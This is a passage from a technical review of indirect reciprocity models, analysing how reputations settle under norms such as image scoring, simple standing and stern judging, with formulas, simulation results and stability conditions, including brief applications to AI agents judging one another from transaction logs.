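| Case | Donations needed, q = 1 | Donations needed, q = 0.1 |
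|---|---|---|
| Image scoring, one third discriminators | 1.5 | 15 |
| Image scoring, all discriminators | 34 | 336 |
| Simple standing, public, all discriminators | 1 | 10 |
| Simple standing, private (as published), all discriminators | 7 | 71 |

The table lists single relaxation times. The distance falls to 5% of its original value after three of them, which is about 1,000 donations for image scoring among discriminators at q = 0.1. An agent that is donor in half its games and recipient in the other half must play twice as many games as the table shows.

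Under public assessment, q is the probability that anyone reports the donation, so a platform that logs every transaction has q = 1. Under private assessment, q is the probability that a particular observer saw the donation, which shrinks as the population grows. If ten onlookers see each donation, q is about 0.1 among 100 agents and about 0.01 among 1,000. Under image scoring, the population of 1,000 would need over 3,000 donations per agent for one relaxation time.

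This large effect gets little attention in the theory because it disappears at equilibrium. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, analyse public reputations that observers update only with some probability. Under a second-order norm with full observation, a good reputation lasts for one round as recipient and is worth b. If observers see only one donation in ten, the reputation lasts ten times as long and is worth 10b, but each donation is only a tenth as likely to affect it. These two changes cancel, so neither the level of cooperation nor the conditions for evolutionary stability change. Kim and Murase prove the same for third-order norms.

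The cancellation requires agents to stay long enough to benefit from their reputations. An agent that retires after five donations will probably never be reassessed at q = 0.1, so a reputation worth 10b gives it little reason to help. Incomplete observation therefore leaves the equilibrium theory intact but could seriously weaken the case for applying it.

Simulations vary in how many interactions they allow for reputations to settle. *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* runs 5,000 donation games among 100 agents before each round of selection, or 50 turns as donor per agent. That is ample for public simple standing, but for a population of discriminators under image scoring it would be only 1.5 relaxation times even at q = 1, with 23% of the initial distance left. In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, reputations update only after every agent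 has acted as donor once towards every other. With 100 agents and one update per round, the slow case of image scoring would take more than 3,000 donations per agent.

### When strategies change in the meantime

So far the mix of strategies has stayed fixed. If it changes, the reputation equilibrium moves too, and reputations have to keep adjusting towards it. *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* works through a simple case in which a fast variable is drawn towards a target that moves along a sine curve. After a short initial phase, the variable stays close to the target, trailing it by about one relaxation time.

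The distance to the moving equilibrium is therefore roughly

lag = (speed at which the equilibrium moves) / (relaxation rate).

Take a population of defectors and discriminators under image scoring, and assume that agents keep their reputations when they switch strategy. The good share then obeys a single equation,

dg/dt = e − [1 − (ε − e)z]·g,

with its equilibrium at g* = e / [1 − (ε − e)z]. Let the share of discriminators grow by one percentage point every ten reassessments.

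| | z = 0.5 | z = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium good share | 1.9% | 7.9% |
| Movement of the equilibrium per reassessment | 0.004 points | 0.060 points |
| Relaxation rate | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Lag | 0.007 points | 0.48 points |
| Lag as a share of the equilibrium | 0.4% | 6% |

As a share of the equilibrium, the lag is (ε − e)·(dz/dt) / [1 − (ε − e)z]². The relaxation rate is squared because the equilibrium also moves faster where reputations adjust slowly. The lag is negligible at z = 0.5, but at z = 0.9 it is 16 times as large relative to the equilibrium, although the relaxation time is only four times as long.

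The formula is an approximation that gets worse as the lag grows. For z = 0.9, it gives a lag of 6%, while solving the equation directly gives 5%. If the discriminators spread ten times faster, by one point per reassessment, the formula gives 60% and the direct solution 27%. The formula then overstates the error, but even an error of 27% means equilibrium reputations are no longer a good guide.

### A test for time-scale separation

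Tikhonov's theorem gives conditions under which the fast variables in a dynamical system, here reputations, can be treated as settled while the slow ones, here strategies, change. As stated in *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems*, it requires that the fast variables have an equilibrium for each value of the slow ones and that all its eigenvalues have real parts below some fixed negative number. The equations must also be smooth with bounded derivatives. Under these conditions, if strategies change slowly enough, reputations that start near the equilibrium approach it quickly and stay within a distance proportional to the ratio of the two speeds. The strategies stay close to the path one would calculate by assuming settled reputations. Berglund and Gentz (2002), in *Geometric singular perturbation theory for stochastic differential equations*, summarise a later result by Neil Fenichel,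 who showed that there is a surface near the equilibria such that a system starting on it stays on it. The lag formula gives the first correction from the equilibrium to that surface.

The eigenvalue condition must hold by the same minimum margin for every mix of strategies the population passes through. Image scoring satisfies it at an error rate of 1%, since the slowest rate of convergence never falls below 0.0298. As the error rate approaches zero, so does the margin, and strategies must change ever more slowly near a population of only discriminators for reputations to keep up.

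A given system should therefore meet two conditions. First, its agents should have been reassessed for at least three relaxation times since the start. Second, from then on, the speed at which the equilibrium moves, divided by the relaxation rate, should be small compared with the equilibrium itself at every mix along the way. If an error of 5% is acceptable, the example with z = 0.5 meets both conditions and the one with z = 0.9 is borderline. If a system fails either condition, payoffs computed at equilibrium can mislead, and one has to simulate reputations and strategies together.

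This calculation is needed even when a model assumes "many interactions". Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2006), in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, varied the number of games played before selection replaced one individual in a population of 100. Their model had no reputations, but the number of games still affected the outcome. In a game where everyone does best by choosing the same strategy, about ten games between replacements were enough to give the standard result, and with very few the inefficient strategy usually won. The Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the better choice only if the other player cooperates too, needed about 100. In donation games, 100 games per replacement would give each agent one turn as donor while the mix of strategies shifts by up to one percentage point. At that speed, image scoring lagged by 27% at z = 0.9, so a number of games that is enough for payoffs may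 be too few for reputations to settle.

Learning agents raise a further difficulty because they can change abruptly. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement learning agents, including some in a population that uses image scoring. To analyze stability, they compute each action's long-run return under the stationary distribution of states, which for image scoring means settled reputations. Their simulations agree with the predictions of this analysis. But their main type of agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in its estimates can turn it from a defector into a discriminator in a single update. In a different game, they also find that agents leave mutual defection sooner when they learn from smaller batches of experience. Smaller batches give reputations less time to settle between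 updates.

The lag formula assumes gradual change, so it doesn't apply when many agents switch strategies together or a developer replaces the model behind them. The equilibrium then jumps, and the first part of the test has to start over. For example, going from half discriminators to 90% in one step under image scoring moves the equilibrium from 1.9% to 7.9%. Reputations then need about 24 reassessments to close 95% of the gap, or about 240 donations per agent at q = 0.1. The relevant comparison is with the number of recorded interactions real agents have between such changes.

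## Conditions under which reputations do not settle

A relaxation time is useful only if reputations have a single equilibrium to converge to. Without the convergence theorem's assumptions, there can be a second stable equilibrium, or a single one that would take longer to reach than any real population lasts.

### Norms that use the donor's past

All five norms in the theorem ignore the donor's own reputation. Third-order norms, which include six of the leading eight, take it into account. Morsky and colleagues write that reputations under third-order norms can be bistable, meaning that there are two stable equilibria and the starting point determines which one they reach. They cite only unpublished research for this and don't name a norm or mix of strategies under which it happens.

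The claim seems to contradict Murase and Hilbe, who proved that there is exactly one equilibrium for every norm up to third order. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* credits Ohtsuki and Iwasa with the same finding for games between two players. But these results concern a population with a single strategy and public reputations. For a mix of strategies, the equation for type i is

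dg_i/dt = A_i(g)·g_i + B_i(g)·(1 − g_i) − g_i

where A_i(g) is the probability that a good donor of that type gets a good verdict, and B_i(g) is the same probability for a bad donor. Both are linear in g, because the recipient is good with probability g.

With only one strategy, g_i equals g and the right-hand side is at most quadratic, so by Murase and Hilbe's argument it crosses zero once. With three strategies, each equation gives g_i = B_i / (1 − A_i + B_i) at equilibrium, and averaging the three fractions produces an equation for g of up to fourth degree. Errors still guarantee at least one solution between 0 and 1, but the argument no longer rules out others, so the proof and the unpublished claim can both be right. Second-order norms avoid the problem because A_i and B_i are then equal and the donor's old reputation cancels out.

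### Observers who watch more or reason more

The theorem also assumes that observers base each judgment on a single action. Morsky and colleagues, again citing unpublished research, say that reputations may not converge when observers see a donor act several times. Their equations are at most cubic, but using several observations makes them quartic. Equations of higher degree can have more equilibria but don't necessarily have them.

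In the theorem, an observer applies the norm mechanically and sometimes records the wrong verdict. Other published models assume observers who know the error rates and consider what the donor probably intended. Morsky and colleagues report that reputations provably converge in some of these models. In the model of Neel Pandula, Akçay and Morsky (2024), where observers use abductive reasoning (inference to a likely explanation), convergence depends in some situations on the parameter values. A proof that holds only for certain values leaves open what happens under others, so it is not evidence that reputations fail to settle there.

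A simple calculation, not taken from the abductive model, suggests why reasoning could create more than one equilibrium. Suppose 5% of intended donations fail and an observer sees a donor refuse a good recipient. If 90% of donors mean to help good recipients, the chance that the refusal was an accident is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.1), or 31%. If 99% mean to help, it is 83%. An observer who excuses probable accidents would therefore condemn the refusal in the first population and excuse it in the second, so both good and bad reputations would help to sustain themselves. The calculation also divides one probability by another, and such ratios (rational functions) appear in the equations of the abductive model but not in those of the theorem.

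### Groups and tipping points

Two stable equilibria are well established for games with more than two players. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* analyses a public goods game in which each of three players can contribute to a pool that is multiplied and shared equally. Reputations are public, everyone follows the same norm and strategy, and the population is infinite. Instead of one recipient, each player faces two others, who may both be good, both be bad, or be one of each.

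The paper searches all 262,144 combinations of norm and strategy and finds 128 that keep cooperation high and evolutionarily stable even when contributions are barely profitable. Under all 128, players contribute when both co-players are good, and a good player withholds when exactly one is bad. Twelve of the 128 have two stable reputation equilibria, one in which most reputations are good and one in which almost all are bad. An unstable equilibrium between the two is the tipping point.

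With two co-players, the probability that both are good is g², and multiplying by the donor's own reputation makes the equation cubic, so it can cross zero three times between 0 and 1. It does so under the 12 norms because they let bad players recover only in groups that contain good players, and such groups hardly ever form when good players are rare.

Under the strictest of the 12 norms, for example, a bad player can regain a good reputation only by contributing alongside two good co-players, and a good player who meets two bad ones loses its good reputation whatever it does. Setting every error rate to 1% in the published equation gives equilibria where 1%, 51% and 98% of players have good reputations. The middle one is the tipping point, so a population that starts at 60% good climbs to 98%, and one that starts at 40% falls to 1%. On a platform with this norm, the decision to list newcomers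 as good or bad could determine the long-run outcome.

According to the paper, bistability appears only when observers wrongly record players as bad much more often than they wrongly record them as good. That claim rests on a test of one family of norms, for which the first error had to be more than about 20 times as common as the second. The example above is bistable with equal error rates, so balanced errors do not prevent bistability under every norm. If one entry of the norm in that example is changed so that a good player can refuse two bad co-players and stay good, the same equation with the same error rates has only the high equilibrium.

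### Recovery from one wrong opinion

The theorem's infinite population hides what happens to a single mistake. In a finite group with private opinions, one can start with everyone approving of everyone, spoil one opinion and see whether it heals. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, derived a condition for this. They let reputations and donations take any value between 0 and 1, so that a small error is a small change in a number. Their condition for recovery is

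Q = −1 + A_x + A_z + A_y·(B_x + B_y) < 0.

The A terms measure how strongly a new verdict responds to the donor's old reputation (A_x), the donor's action (A_y) and the recipient's reputation (A_z). The B terms measure how strongly an action responds to the donor's view of itself (B_x) and of the recipient (B_y). All are slopes at the state where everyone is good. Q sets the largest eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for two to five agents and conjecture that the pattern holds for any number.

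For the leading eight norms, numbered L1 to L8 in this literature, A_x and B_x are 0 and A_y and B_y are 1, so Q reduces to A_z. Its value depends on whether a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good. Under L1, L4 and the norms called simple standing and staying, the donor stays good and Q is 0. Under L2, L5 and the norms called stern judging and judging, the donor becomes bad, Q is 1 and a small disagreement grows.

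Q = 0 is the borderline case. In simulations with 50 agents, simple standing repaired small disagreements, but ever more slowly as they shrank. The reputation equations for private simple standing are consistent with this. If both observers reassess, the relaxation time among discriminators rises from 3.6 reassessments when both error rates are 1% to about 35 when they are 0.01%. Making agents respond a little less sharply removes the problem. Lee and colleagues tested a variant with A_y and B_y at 0.9 and the other slopes at 0, which gives Q = −0.19. With 40% of donations observed, as in their simulations, the relaxation time is about 13 donations per agent.

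A condition of this kind shows whether opinions recover from a small error, but not how long they take to recover from a complete reversal. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated this for 60 agents with good-or-bad opinions in *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*. At the start, agent 1 wrongly considers agent 2 bad, and every other opinion is good. At each step, a random group of ten forms, and one member acts as donor towards the other nine. Everyone observes the action correctly, and no further errors occur.

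The outcome depends on how many bad members make a group bad. If one bad member out of nine is tolerable, all of the leading eight recover in an expected 60 steps, or one turn as donor per agent, because agent 2 only has to act once to regain a good reputation. If all nine must be good, recovery is still certain under L2, L5 and stern judging, but the expected time exceeds 10¹³ steps for L2 and L5, which is more than 100 billion turns as donor per agent, and 10³⁹ steps for stern judging.

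Under L2 and L5, a good donor who helps a bad group becomes bad, while a bad donor who does so becomes good. Once agent 1 considers most groups bad, each act of help therefore reverses the helper's reputation with agent 1. Agent 1's opinions then behave much like 59 coins turned over one at a time, and recovery requires all of them to show heads at once. Recovery is even slower under stern judging, because a bad donor cannot become good by helping a group that agent 1 considers bad. The donor must either help a group that agent 1 considers good or refuse one that agent 1 considers bad. Groups that agent 1 considers good are rare. If agent 1 approves of 30 of the 59 possible recipients, the chance that nine random ones are all good is about one in 900. Refusals are also limited, because the other agents all approve of one another and so refuse a group only when it includes agent 1 and they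 consider agent 1 bad.

Wei and colleagues ran their simulations for 200,000 steps, and many runs under these three norms had not recovered by the end, although the proof shows that all of them eventually do. The simulations are the better guide for practical purposes.

### Factions under stern judging

With one recipient at a time, stern judging does not always recover from the single wrong opinion. Wei and colleagues give the chance of recovery as 1 − 1/N, or 59 in 60 for 60 agents. Otherwise, agent 1 ends up at odds with everyone else and stays that way if no further errors occur.

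*Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs* (Bae, Shimada and Baek, 2024) shows where a series of such errors leads. In a complete graph, every agent is connected to every other, so all of them observe every donation. The model thus drops the theorem's assumption that observers judge independently, and it also drops the assumption of an infinite population. If good is +1 and bad is −1, stern judging sets an observer's new opinion of the donor to the observer's opinion of the recipient multiplied by the donor's opinion of the recipient. Opinions stop changing only when this product matches the existing opinion for every observer, donor and recipient. This happens only when all agents approve of one another or when they split into two factions whose members approve of their own side and condemn the other.

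N agents can be arranged into at most two factions in 2^(N−1) ways. Bae and colleagues prove that a single assessment error can move at most one agent between factions, and that all the arrangements become equally likely in the long run as errors become rare. This happens because reversing every opinion by and about one agent, except its opinion of itself, turns any sequence of events the norm allows into another allowed sequence with the same probability. A friendly population is therefore as likely to cast out a particular agent as to take it back. With 20 agents, only one of the 524,288 arrangements has everyone on good terms, and most of the others split the population roughly in half.

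A split into two equal factions is compatible with the theorem that puts the good share under private stern judging at 50%, because each agent in such a split approves of about half the others. The probability that two agents both approve of a third, g2, is about one quarter whether opinions are factional or random. The theorem's variables therefore cannot be used to distinguish frozen factions from random opinions, although an agent in a faction can predict exactly who will help it.

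The norm L4 differs from stern judging only in that a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good. Bae and colleagues find that this leads large populations to universal approval. *Controlling sternness in judging a good person who helps the bad* (Le, Bae and colleagues, 2025) simulates two ways of introducing this exception. When every agent in a population of size N made the exception with a small probability p, the factions merged once N·p was well above 1, so agents in larger populations needed to make it less often. When some agents adopted L4 fully and the rest kept stern judging, the factions became more unequal but disappeared only when nearly everyone had switched.

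Other strict norms can produce more than two camps. *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (2025) finds one giant cluster alongside smaller ones under the judging norm, which differs from stern judging in that a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad.

### What to check before assuming one equilibrium

An analyst should first establish what observers base their verdicts on. The theorem does not apply if they consult the donor's record, weigh several actions or judge behaviour towards a group. It therefore does not apply to an AI agent that reads a partner's whole history before judging it, because that agent consults the record and weighs several actions.

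The next check is the pair of runs suggested for image scoring, one starting with all reputations good and the other with all bad. With public reputations, a single strategy and a large population, these two runs are enough. The state is then a single number, the share of agents with good reputations, and its paths from different starting points cannot cross. If both runs end at the same share, every start in between does too. With private opinions or several strategies, both runs could reach the same equilibrium and miss another, so further runs should start from mixed states, including one with two hostile factions.

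Averages are also not enough for analysing private opinions. A further check is to pick random trios of observer, donor and recipient and multiply the three opinions that enter the stern-judging rule. The product is +1 in about half of the trios if opinions are random and evenly split, and in all of them if the population has divided into two factions.

One can plant a single false opinion in an otherwise friendly population and count the donations per agent until it disappears. If the opinion lasts longer than agents typically stay in the system, payoffs calculated at the equilibrium are a poor guide to what those agents will earn.

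## What happens to each norm when opinions are private

Under private assessment, one false opinion can produce others, because donors and observers may disagree about the recipient. How far a disagreement spreads depends on how the norm treats donors who meet bad recipients.

### How disagreements spread

Suppose two observers watch the same donor. One considers the recipient good, the other considers it bad, and neither makes an error. The table shows what each concludes about the donor, with the observer who considers the recipient good listed first.

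| Norm | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good / good | bad / bad |
| Simple standing | good / good | bad / good |
| Shunning | good / bad | bad / bad |
| Staying | good / no change | bad / no change |
| Stern judging | good / bad | bad / good |

Under stern judging, observers who disagree about a recipient end up disagreeing about the donor too, whether or not it helps. Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, conclude that the norm cannot repair these disagreements. They simulated 100 agents who all began with good reputations. On average, 99% of the agents watched each donation, and observers made assessment errors 1% of the time. At first nearly everyone shared the same opinion of each agent, but after 5,000 donations, or 50 per agent, opinions looked random. Uchida and Sasaki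 also proved that agents end up approving of one another with probability one half unless everyone sees every donation and nobody makes an assessment error.

One can calculate how fast this happens if everyone watches every donation. Two observers who agree about the recipient will disagree about the donor only if exactly one of them makes an error. Starting from full agreement, the share of pairs who disagree about a random agent after t reassessments is

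½·[1 − exp(−4·e2·(1 − e2)·t)].

With 1% errors, the relaxation time is about 25 reassessments, and 43% of pairs still disagree after 50 reassessments. Morsky and colleagues' equations for private assessment give a much shorter relaxation time, between 1.0 and 2.6, because they assume that observers watch different donations.

Under simple standing, a disagreement about the recipient leads to disagreement about the donor only if the donor refuses to help. Suppose everyone watches every donation, and C alone wrongly considers A bad. Any other donor who meets A helps, and all observers approve, including C. If C is the donor, it refuses, and everyone else considers C bad. Because they agree about C, whoever refuses C next keeps a good reputation, and the bad reputation spreads no further.

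C is rarely the one who meets A, but when it does, almost everyone in the population comes to see C as bad. On average, the rarity of the meeting offsets the number of good opinions lost, so each mistaken bad opinion leads to about one more. About 2% of opinions are therefore bad when 1% of assessments are wrong.

Image scoring is immune to disagreements about recipients because it ignores their reputations when judging donors. Two observers of the same donation reach the same verdict unless one of them makes an error. If they watch different donations, they may disagree about a donor who helped one recipient and refused another, but this disagreement does not affect how they judge the next donor. Bad reputations still pass from recipients to the discriminators who refuse them, as they do under public assessment.

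### The leading eight against unconditional strategies

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, let each of the leading eight compete with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors in a population of 50 agents. Helping gave the recipient a benefit of 5 at a cost of 1 to the donor. Each third party had a 90% chance of seeing a donor's decision, and anyone who learned of the decision had a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. Agents usually copied others who earned more, and very occasionally tried a random strategy.

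The next table shows the three judgements on which the leading eight differ and the share of time each norm was in use in the long run.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | 30.0% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | good | bad | 89.1% |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good | 0.5% |
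| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | bad | bad | good | 0.0% |
| L7 (staying) | good | bad | bad | 24.4% |
| L8 (judging) | bad | bad | bad | 50.0% |

The figure for L8 is misleading because its followers come to consider everyone bad and never help. Only L1, L2 and L7 sustained any cooperation. In populations with L1 or L7, unconditional cooperators displaced the norm's followers, defectors displaced the cooperators, and the norm's followers eventually displaced the defectors, restarting the cycle. Defectors were the hardest to displace, so the population consisted of defectors most of the time.

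L3 to L6 could not complete this cycle. Under these norms, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes good, so defectors gain good reputations by refusing one another. In a population with equal numbers of all three types, followers of L3 and L4 approved of 31% of the defectors, followers of L5 approved of 42% and followers of L6 approved of 50%. Once everyone defected, a single agent with another strategy had less than a one in 1,000 chance of taking over the population, compared with one in 50 if strategy made no difference to earnings.

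L2 did best but did not produce full cooperation. Even when everyone observed every donation, a population of L2 followers helped less than 70% of the time once the error rate exceeded 5%. Hilbe and colleagues also found that strategies differing from L2 in a single entry might invade it.

### Tracking how many agents approve

Simulations like these make it hard to tell whether a norm fails because of its rules or because of the chosen benefit and error rate. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) replaced the full record of who approves of whom with each agent's goodness, the share of the population that considers it good. They calculated how many agents have each level of goodness at equilibrium.

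The calculation assumes a large population in which everyone watches every donation and judges it privately. A recipient with goodness p gets help from a random discriminator with probability p. Under simple standing, if the donor helps, everyone who makes no error approves, so the donor's goodness becomes 1 − e2. If it refuses, observers who consider the recipient good disapprove and the rest approve, which gives a new goodness of

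e2·p + (1 − e2)·(1 − p).

With 1% assessment errors and no execution errors, repeatedly applying these two rules sorts the population into three main groups. About 98% of agents have a goodness of 99%. Another 1% have refused a recipient whom nearly everyone likes, and only 2% of the population approve of them. The last 1% have refused one of those unpopular agents and have a goodness of about 97%. Average goodness is 98%, compared with about 3% for a lone defector, so simple standing still clearly distinguishes a defector from the rest of the population.

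Under image scoring, the same procedure produces only two groups, because an agent's goodness is 1 − e2 after it helps and e2 after it refuses. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, where Fujimoto and Ohtsuki introduced the method, shows that such distributions closely match simulations.

### Which norms resist invasion

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested discriminators following each of the 16 second-order norms against one another. Apart from the norm that calls everyone bad, only simple standing and shunning could resist all the others. At an assessment error rate of 10%, simple standing was stable for b/c between 1.92 and 4.38. Shunning was stable only between 5.96 and 6.43, and its followers hardly ever helped. Stern judging was never stable, because its followers cannot tell one another from defectors.

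The upper limit for simple standing assumes a rival norm that calls everyone good. Followers of that norm also make assessment errors, so at this error rate they refuse one recipient in ten. An agent that always helps is a stronger rival. In the same model, it earns 0.9b − c over one turn as donor and one as recipient, while followers of simple standing earn about 0.815(b − c). Unconditional cooperators can therefore invade once b/c exceeds about 2.2, which leaves only a narrow range above the lower limit of 1.92.

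Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, tested the norms against true unconditional strategies. They also tracked whether each agent considered itself good, which some of the norms require, and solved the resulting equations numerically. The norms fell into three groups.

| Norms | Cooperation when assessment errors are rare | Resistance to unconditional strategies |
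|---|---|---|
| L1, L3, L4, L7 | nearly complete | stable for b/c between 1 and 2 |
| L2, L5 | about 80% | stable over a wider range |
| L6, L8 | at most half | L6 never resists defectors; L8 does so only at very high b/c |

The limits of 1 and 2 follow from a short calculation and apply without execution errors, as assessment errors become very rare. Followers of L1, L3, L4 and L7 help one another in a fraction 1 − 2e2 of encounters, so each earns (1 − 2e2)(b − c). An unconditional cooperator loses c by helping every time but receives help more often, with probability 1 − e2, and so earns (1 − e2)b − c. The cooperator does better if e2·b exceeds 2e2·c, that is, if b is more than twice c, so these norms are no longer stable when helping is especially worthwhile.

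L2 and L5 resist unconditional cooperators better because a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. The same judgement lets disagreements spread, since an observer who considers the recipient good will still approve of the donor. Under L2 and L5, the spread stops when a bad donor helps someone, because all observers then approve of the donor regardless of what they think of the recipient. Under L6 and L8, observers who disagree about the recipient would still disagree about the donor.

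These results explain much of what Hilbe and colleagues found. They used a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, well above the limit of 2, so unconditional cooperators should be able to invade L1, L3, L4 and L7. But this doesn't fully explain why L3 and L4 sustained no cooperation at any ratio they tried, and it doesn't explain why L5 did so much worse than L2. Both happened because defectors are hard to displace, and testing whether rare newcomers can invade a norm that everyone already follows does not measure that difficulty. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki likewise attribute their disagreement with Hilbe and colleagues over simple standing to the studies' different criteria.

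### When opinions are independent

In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's models, agents judge privately but all watch the same donations, so their opinions are correlated. Murase and Hilbe (2024) proved in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent, meaning that one agent's opinion of a recipient reveals nothing about another's. Opinions are independent, for instance, if a single random observer sees each donation.

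Their proof considers a rare mutant in a population where everyone follows the same norm. The mutant may choose whom to help by any rule it likes. But its opinions of recipients are unrelated to those of its observers, so from an observer's point of view it helps at random. Only its overall frequency of helping, p, affects its reputation. The chance that residents help it rises or falls in a straight line with p, and its payoff has the form

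(b·P − c)·p + constant,

where P is the gain in the probability of receiving help that comes from helping rather than refusing.

A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so conditional helping never earns more than both always helping and never helping. The mutant does best by always helping if b·P is greater than c, and by never helping if b·P is less than c. If b·P equals c, every mutant earns the same as the residents and can spread by chance. Generous Scoring, a first-order norm, meets this condition, so Glynatsi and colleagues classify it as an equalizer.

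Murase and Hilbe add a second argument that also covers more complicated norms. Residents cannot tell another resident from a mutant that helps at random, as often as residents do on average. The mutant therefore earns the same as residents however common it becomes, so it can spread by chance.

### Why shared observation makes a difference

The theorem doesn't contradict Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, because agents who watch the same donations have correlated opinions. The correlation can look small. Under simple standing with 2% assessment errors, an agent approves of a recipient with probability of about 96%, which rises to 98% if another agent approves of that recipient.

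The difference is much larger when an agent disapproves of the recipient. If opinions were independent, another agent would approve of that recipient with probability 96%. With shared observation, the probability is only about one half, because about half of bad opinions are isolated mistakes and nearly everyone shares the other half. A discriminator that refuses a recipient it considers bad therefore saves c but has about an even chance of losing an observer's good opinion, which is worth b. Refusing is the better choice if b/2 is less than c, which gives the same upper limit of 2 for b/c.

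Agents who follow stern judging end up with independent opinions even when they all watch the same donations, because they cannot repair disagreements. They do best by never helping.

The next table shows the share of good opinions in a population of discriminators with 1% assessment errors and no execution errors. Leaving out execution errors raises the figure for image scoring from 34% to 50%. The final column is derived from Morsky and colleagues' equations for private assessment.

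| Norm | Public | Private, same donations | Private, separate donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shunning | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Staying | 99% | 98% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% | 50% |

The middle column would come closest to describing AI agents that read a common transaction log but judge its entries themselves. The last column would be the better guide if each agent knew only about its own sample of transactions. Under simple standing, as errors become rarer, the share of bad opinions falls proportionally much more slowly if agents watch separate donations. When errors are rare, that share is about 2·e2 if agents watch the same donations, but about the square root of e2 if they watch separate ones. At an error rate of 0.01%, the shares are 0.02% and 1%.

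Measuring how often agents agree can show whether their opinions are independent. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, use r² + (1 − r)² as the baseline for independent opinions, where r is the share of good opinions. If r is 60%, the baseline is 52%, but agreement could be as high as 100%. Overall agreement is less useful when nearly everyone has a good reputation. For simple standing in the middle column, for example, agreement is 98% and the baseline is 96%. A better test is how often a second observer agrees when the first considers an agent bad. In the middle column, the second observer agrees about 50% of the time, compared with 2% if opinions were independent.

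### Reputations can survive when cooperation does not

A norm's reputations still work under private assessment if they separate helpers from free riders. For the norm to sustain cooperation, agents who act on those reputations must also do at least as well as agents who use other strategies.

Simple standing with separate observation meets only the first condition. In the last column of the table, 91% of opinions about discriminators are good, compared with 10% for a lone defector. But with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, a discriminator earns 1.82 per pair of turns and a lone unconditional cooperator earns 1.97. Discriminators lose more by refusing recipients whom others consider good than they save by not donating.

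The theorem applies to at most two strategies at once, so it does not cover what happens after cooperators have spread. Murase and Hilbe cite earlier research suggesting that simple standing and unconditional cooperation can coexist and keep defectors out. Adding payoffs to the equations of Morsky and colleagues gives the same result, with a stable mixture of about 35% discriminators and 65% cooperators. Residents of this mixture earn 1.990, and a defector who enters it earns 1.986.

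Defectors do slightly worse because opinions in a mixture are not quite independent. Any two observers are both more likely to approve of a cooperator than of a discriminator, so g2 is slightly larger than g². If the two were equal, defectors would earn as much as everyone else. The difference in earnings is less than 0.2%, and in a small population chance could easily outweigh it.

L2 shows the opposite pattern when everyone watches the same donations. Its reputations are less accurate than those of simple standing. Its followers refuse about one recipient in five even when errors are rare, but they resist unconditional cooperators at higher benefits. Under image scoring, disagreements about recipients cannot distort reputations, so whether cooperation survives depends on whether discriminators can refuse anyone without losing too much themselves.

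## Whether image scoring can keep cooperation stable

Disagreements about recipients don't affect image scoring, so its stability depends on what the three strategies earn. We can calculate these earnings from the reputation equilibrium of Morsky and colleagues.

### Payoffs at the reputation equilibrium

Consider an agent that acts once as donor and once as recipient. Cooperators try to help everyone, so every agent can expect bx from them. Discriminators try to help an agent with the probability that it looks good, which is ε for a cooperator, e for a defector and g_z = e + (ε − e)g for another discriminator. As donors, cooperators pay c and defectors pay nothing. Discriminators pay c only if the recipient looks good, which has probability g. Since intended donations succeed with probability 1 − e1, the payoffs are

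cooperator: (1 − e1)(bx + bzε − c)

defector: (1 − e1)(bx + bze)

discriminator: (1 − e1)(bx + bzg_z − cg)

A cooperator earns (1 − e1)[bz(ε − e) − c] more than a defector, and a discriminator's advantage over a defector is g times that amount. The discriminator's payoff is therefore a weighted average of the other two, with weight g on the cooperator's, so it can never be strictly the highest.

All three strategies tie when the square bracket is zero, that is, when

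z = c / [b(ε − e)].

This share is 0.206 when b/c = 5 and both error rates are 1%. The next table gives payoffs for c = 1 and b = 5 when cooperators and defectors each make up half of the remaining population.

| Share of discriminators | Cooperator | Discriminator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.72 | 1.98 | 2.23 |
| 20.6% | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 50% | 2.67 | 1.95 | 1.26 |

When the share of discriminators is below the point where the strategies tie, defectors do best, because too few agents check reputations for a good reputation to bring an agent more than it gives up by helping. Cooperators do best once the share passes that point. In a population made up only of discriminators, for example, each earns 1.33, while a lone cooperator among them earns 3.86.

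### The discriminator's dilemma

A donor that helps raises its chance of looking good by ε − e, or 97 percentage points. Looking good is worth b whenever the agent later meets a discriminator, so the donor gives up c to help and gains bz(ε − e) in return. Neither amount depends on the recipient's reputation, so the donor should help everyone if the gain is larger than c and no one if it is smaller. A discriminator that refuses a bad recipient saves c but loses its own good reputation, which may be worth far more.

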